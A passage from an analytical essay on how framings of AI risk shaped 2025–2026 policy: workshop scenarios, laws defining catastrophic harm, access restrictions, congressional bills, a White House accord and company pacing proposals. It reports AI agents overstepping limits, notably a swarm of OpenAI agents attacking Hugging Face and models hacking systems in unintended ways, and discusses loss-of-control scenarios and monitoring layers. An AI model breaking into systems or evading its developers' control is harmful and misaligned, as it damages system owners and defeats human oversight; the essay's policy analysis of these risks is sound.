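| Rogue ASI: superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building it |

The scenarios clearly cover rogue actors, structural harm and the worst case, but carelessness has no scenario of its own. It appears in Precarious Precipice, where countries rush unreliable AI into critical infrastructure, and in Rogue ASI, where reckless developers outcompete careful ones.

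Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because these are harder to deal with and more neglected. They consider it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence by 2030, but two of their five scenarios assume such control because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it. An official who took the five scenarios as a guide to what is likely would therefore be misled.

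The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of this would be too large to ignore. That is a good reason to make plans, though it doesn't determine which plans a government should make. The finding is also less independent than it sounds, because participants received a background paper with the scenarios before the workshop, and three of the five scenarios already included superintelligence.

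The recommendations are more ambitious than the finding. They include arms-control agreements on AI, limits on uses such as launching nuclear missiles, and checks to stop a chief executive or political leader from taking sole control of it. The strongest is that nobody should develop human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Another is to remove regulatory obstacles to adopting reliable AI. A government could do both, but revenue from wider adoption might help companies pay for the systems the government wanted to prevent.

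The report doesn't trace any Canadian decision to the workshop. It describes its findings as preliminary and notes that participants don't necessarily agree with them. The workshop may have influenced the officials who attended, but such influence seldom leaves a public record.

There is better evidence that the 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack changed policy, since the American government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population later that year. But the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and the order, and they would probably have led to a large order even without the exercise.

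### A vice president reads *AI 2027*

In May 2025, about seven weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which would leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

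The remark shows that a detailed scenario can reach a very senior official quickly, but it is poor evidence that the scenario changed Vance's views. In February 2025, before the scenario was published, Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

Vance's answer also closely resembles the reasoning that leads to disaster in the story's race ending, where a committee keeps using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is two months behind. That ending is meant as a warning about racing, but a reader who already sees China as the main danger could finish the story more convinced that America has to win.

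### What the laws count as a catastrophe

Laws are stronger evidence of which scenarios lawmakers have in mind, because lawmakers have to name the harms that a legal definition covers. The three laws below apply to developers of the most advanced models.

| Text | Size of harm | Causes it names | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025), "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by AI without meaningful human oversight; AI that evades its developer's or user's control | Yes |
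| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, "critical harm" | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | The same four kinds of weapon; AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Not required |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), "systemic risk" | No fixed number | The same four kinds of weapon, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus other risks the developer identifies | Not required |

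New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators that brought it largely into line with California's law.

The American definitions combine the rogue-actor framing with loss of control. Their threshold for harm is far below extinction, so a legislator who rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's worst-case scenario could still vote for a law that covers an accident killing 51 people.

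The definition in SB 53 leaves out most harm caused by carelessness. The invented blackout from the first section would presumably kill many thousands of people, many times the law's threshold, but it probably falls outside the definition. A faulty update isn't a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and agents that misread demand haven't evaded anyone's control. The same deaths would count if the agents had attacked the grids without human oversight. New York's original wording could cover more carelessness because it mentioned recklessness and gross negligence, but it applied those terms to the AI's conduct, not the company's.

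These laws do address carelessness through the duties they impose. California requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. These are ordinary remedies for corporate carelessness, but the law applies them mainly to harms that involve a weapon or an AI acting on its own.

The single-incident rule excludes some gradual harm. Suppose a medical AI causes 40 extra deaths at each of 100 hospitals. That is 4,000 deaths, but if each hospital counts as a separate incident, none reaches 50. Even without the words "single incident", the law wouldn't cover these deaths, because a medical AI that gives bad advice doesn't fit any of the listed causes. Gradual disempowerment is further outside the law's scope, since it need not kill anyone or damage property. Other laws, such as those on competition, employment and medical devices,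 may cover parts of these harms.

SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. It would therefore not cover a president who used AI to gather power legally, though many writers on misuse consider that one of the most serious dangers.

The European code comes closest to the structural framing. It helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which defines systemic risk to include harm to "society as a whole". The code also asks developers to consider whether a harm could compound, cascade or be hard to reverse, which is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If thousands of companies gradually replaced their staff with ordinary AI, it would be hard to show that any one model was responsible.

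Lawmakers may have left out structural harm for practical reasons. A law that fines companies needs an event that a company could have foreseen and a court could recognise, and structural scenarios rarely contain one. So the omission doesn't prove that lawmakers found stories about terrorists more convincing.

### Restricting access and spreading it

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that a remedy for one bad future can make another more likely. Some dangers call for controls, such as limiting the strongest models to governments and trusted organisations, while others call for putting strong AI in many hands so that nobody can dominate everyone else.

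The Commerce Department used the first approach in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline (Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). Mythos 5 later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. People worried about hackers could welcome that decision, while people worried about powerful governments might notice that one department could decide who had access to the best AI.

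The table applies both policies to the four framings, with the rogue actor framing split in two. Barak discusses the effects on terrorists, leaders and inequality. Most of the other entries are inferences.

| Framing | Only vetted users get the strongest models | Everyone gets them, with monitoring for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case (loss of control) | Fewer agents act in the world, but fewer outsiders can notice trouble | Outsiders find faults sooner, but more agents act in the world |
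| Rogue actor: terrorist or criminal | Helps until similar models are freely available | Helps attackers unless the monitoring catches them |
| Rogue actor: a leader seizing power | Makes it easier, because watchdogs have weaker AI | Makes it harder, because courts and journalists have strong AI too |
| Incompetence | Fewer careless users, but a developer's mistakes stay hidden longer | More careless users, but mistakes come to light sooner |
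| Near-median structural | Slows dependence on AI but widens inequality | Spreads the benefits but speeds up dependence |

Suppose restricting access would cut the chance of a terrible attack from 4% to 2% but raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 1% to 2%. The restriction is worthwhile only if the dictatorship would be less than twice as bad as the attack. An official who had read only about terrorists would see the benefit but overlook the added risk of dictatorship.

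Barak wants restrictions to be narrow and aimed at specific, measurable risks. Monitoring could also make the choice between wide access and restriction less stark. A North Korean intelligence officer has little to lose by asking an American model for help if the only risk is a refusal, but much more if the company might detect the plan. A company can't detect much if it deletes its customers' conversations, so Barak suggests letting AI monitors read them under strict rules, with no access for people. The preference for wide access also suits Barak's employer, OpenAI, which makes money by selling AI widely.

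A pause has similar trade-offs, and Barak points out that people use the word for very different policies. It could mean training no larger models, stopping all AI research, stopping only research that makes models more capable, or switching off models already in use. Barak thinks the best reason for a pause is to let safety research catch up. But if companies stopped training new models and kept selling the old ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested a bomb.

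Enforcing a pause might require intrusive inspections, which could concentrate power. But *AI 2040*, which combines a slowdown with open research and wide access to AI, pleasantly surprised Barak. His reaction suggests that the conflict between slowing AI and preventing concentrated power depends partly on how a government designs the policy.

### Congress after the September warnings

The warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks reached Congress within hours. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported three days after Coxon's post that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their proposals had little in common:

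- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems.
- Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wanted a bipartisan select committee on AI.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.
- Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted careful policymaking that would still let AI flourish.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, went furthest. The day after Coxon's post, he announced a bipartisan briefing for senators on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (quoted in Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident.

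On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill is the clearest case of a worst-case framing with a matching remedy. It also has two of the partisan triggers: a very strong policy tool and sponsors whom PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes as leading progressives.

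The Republican leaders of both chambers showed little urgency. Solender noted that the House had only four working days left before the November elections and that many Democrats were already describing AI as a task for 2027.

Extreme warnings also put some lawmakers off. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually lose credibility. The Democrat still supported a select committee, partly so that other people's staff would have to learn about AI. Earlier in the year, Amodei had complained that some of the least sensible people in the debate in 2023 and 2024 used language that sounded like religion or science fiction. He thought a backlash was inevitable because they demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

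### The White House accord

President Trump resisted even mild oversight because of the race with China. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing new models, telling reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). In June he signed a voluntary version, which can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of it.

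Banks and other large firms use similar layers to catch their own mistakes, so the accord mostly treats AI risk as a problem of careless organisations. It also mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links the unintended hacking to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and sounding optimistic.

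Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This makes the terms harder to follow, because the Sanders bill would ban superintelligence while the White House now uses nearly the same term for AI in general.

### Proposals from the companies

The weekend after Coxon's post, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

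Amodei gave two reasons for writing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

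That scenario is much more modest than extinction. It starts from a real event and changes only the agents' ability, so it is easier to check than the Sable story. A sceptic can also support the remedy without accepting that AI might kill everyone. Amodei also argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

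In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives push companies into a dangerous race but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection follows from the structural framing, because if incentives are the problem, the companies that face them are poor judges of how fast to go.

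In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also pace AI progress generally and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

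Karpf notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favourably to the September essay. The two companies had already taken a similar position in July, when Scribner reports that both supported a call for governments to create a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in ability. The argument for coordination does not depend on the September warnings, because a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors in any case.

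### How far framing can take the credit

Lawmakers who read the same warnings in the same week responded very differently. Sanders proposed a ban, Moran asked for prudence, the anonymous Democrat thought Coxon was wrong, and the Republican leadership carried on with a bill about data centres. The framing can't explain these differences because it was the same for all of them. Party, ideology and existing views about regulation are more likely explanations.

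Several of the remedies also predated the warnings. Scribner's article, published the day after Coxon's post, already listed a permanent ban on superintelligence among the ideas before Congress. Amodei's plan included a commitment that Anthropic would have found hard to arrange in four or five days.

The warnings are the most likely to have affected when policymakers acted. Members of Congress cited them when calling for action, and Sanders arranged the Senate briefing in response. Without Coxon's post, the briefing might have happened months later or not at all. But the post came soon after investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face incident and two months before an election, and both could also have affected the timing.

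There is stronger evidence that real incidents shaped what the proposals contain. Amodei cited one, and the accord's language about hacking closely follows the companies' disclosures. Incidents also have to be framed before anyone can act on them, as the competing accounts of the Medicare breach showed. In response to AI agents breaking into other people's systems, the accord called for better auditing. Six days earlier, the Sanders bill had proposed prison for anyone who built AI much more powerful than those agents.
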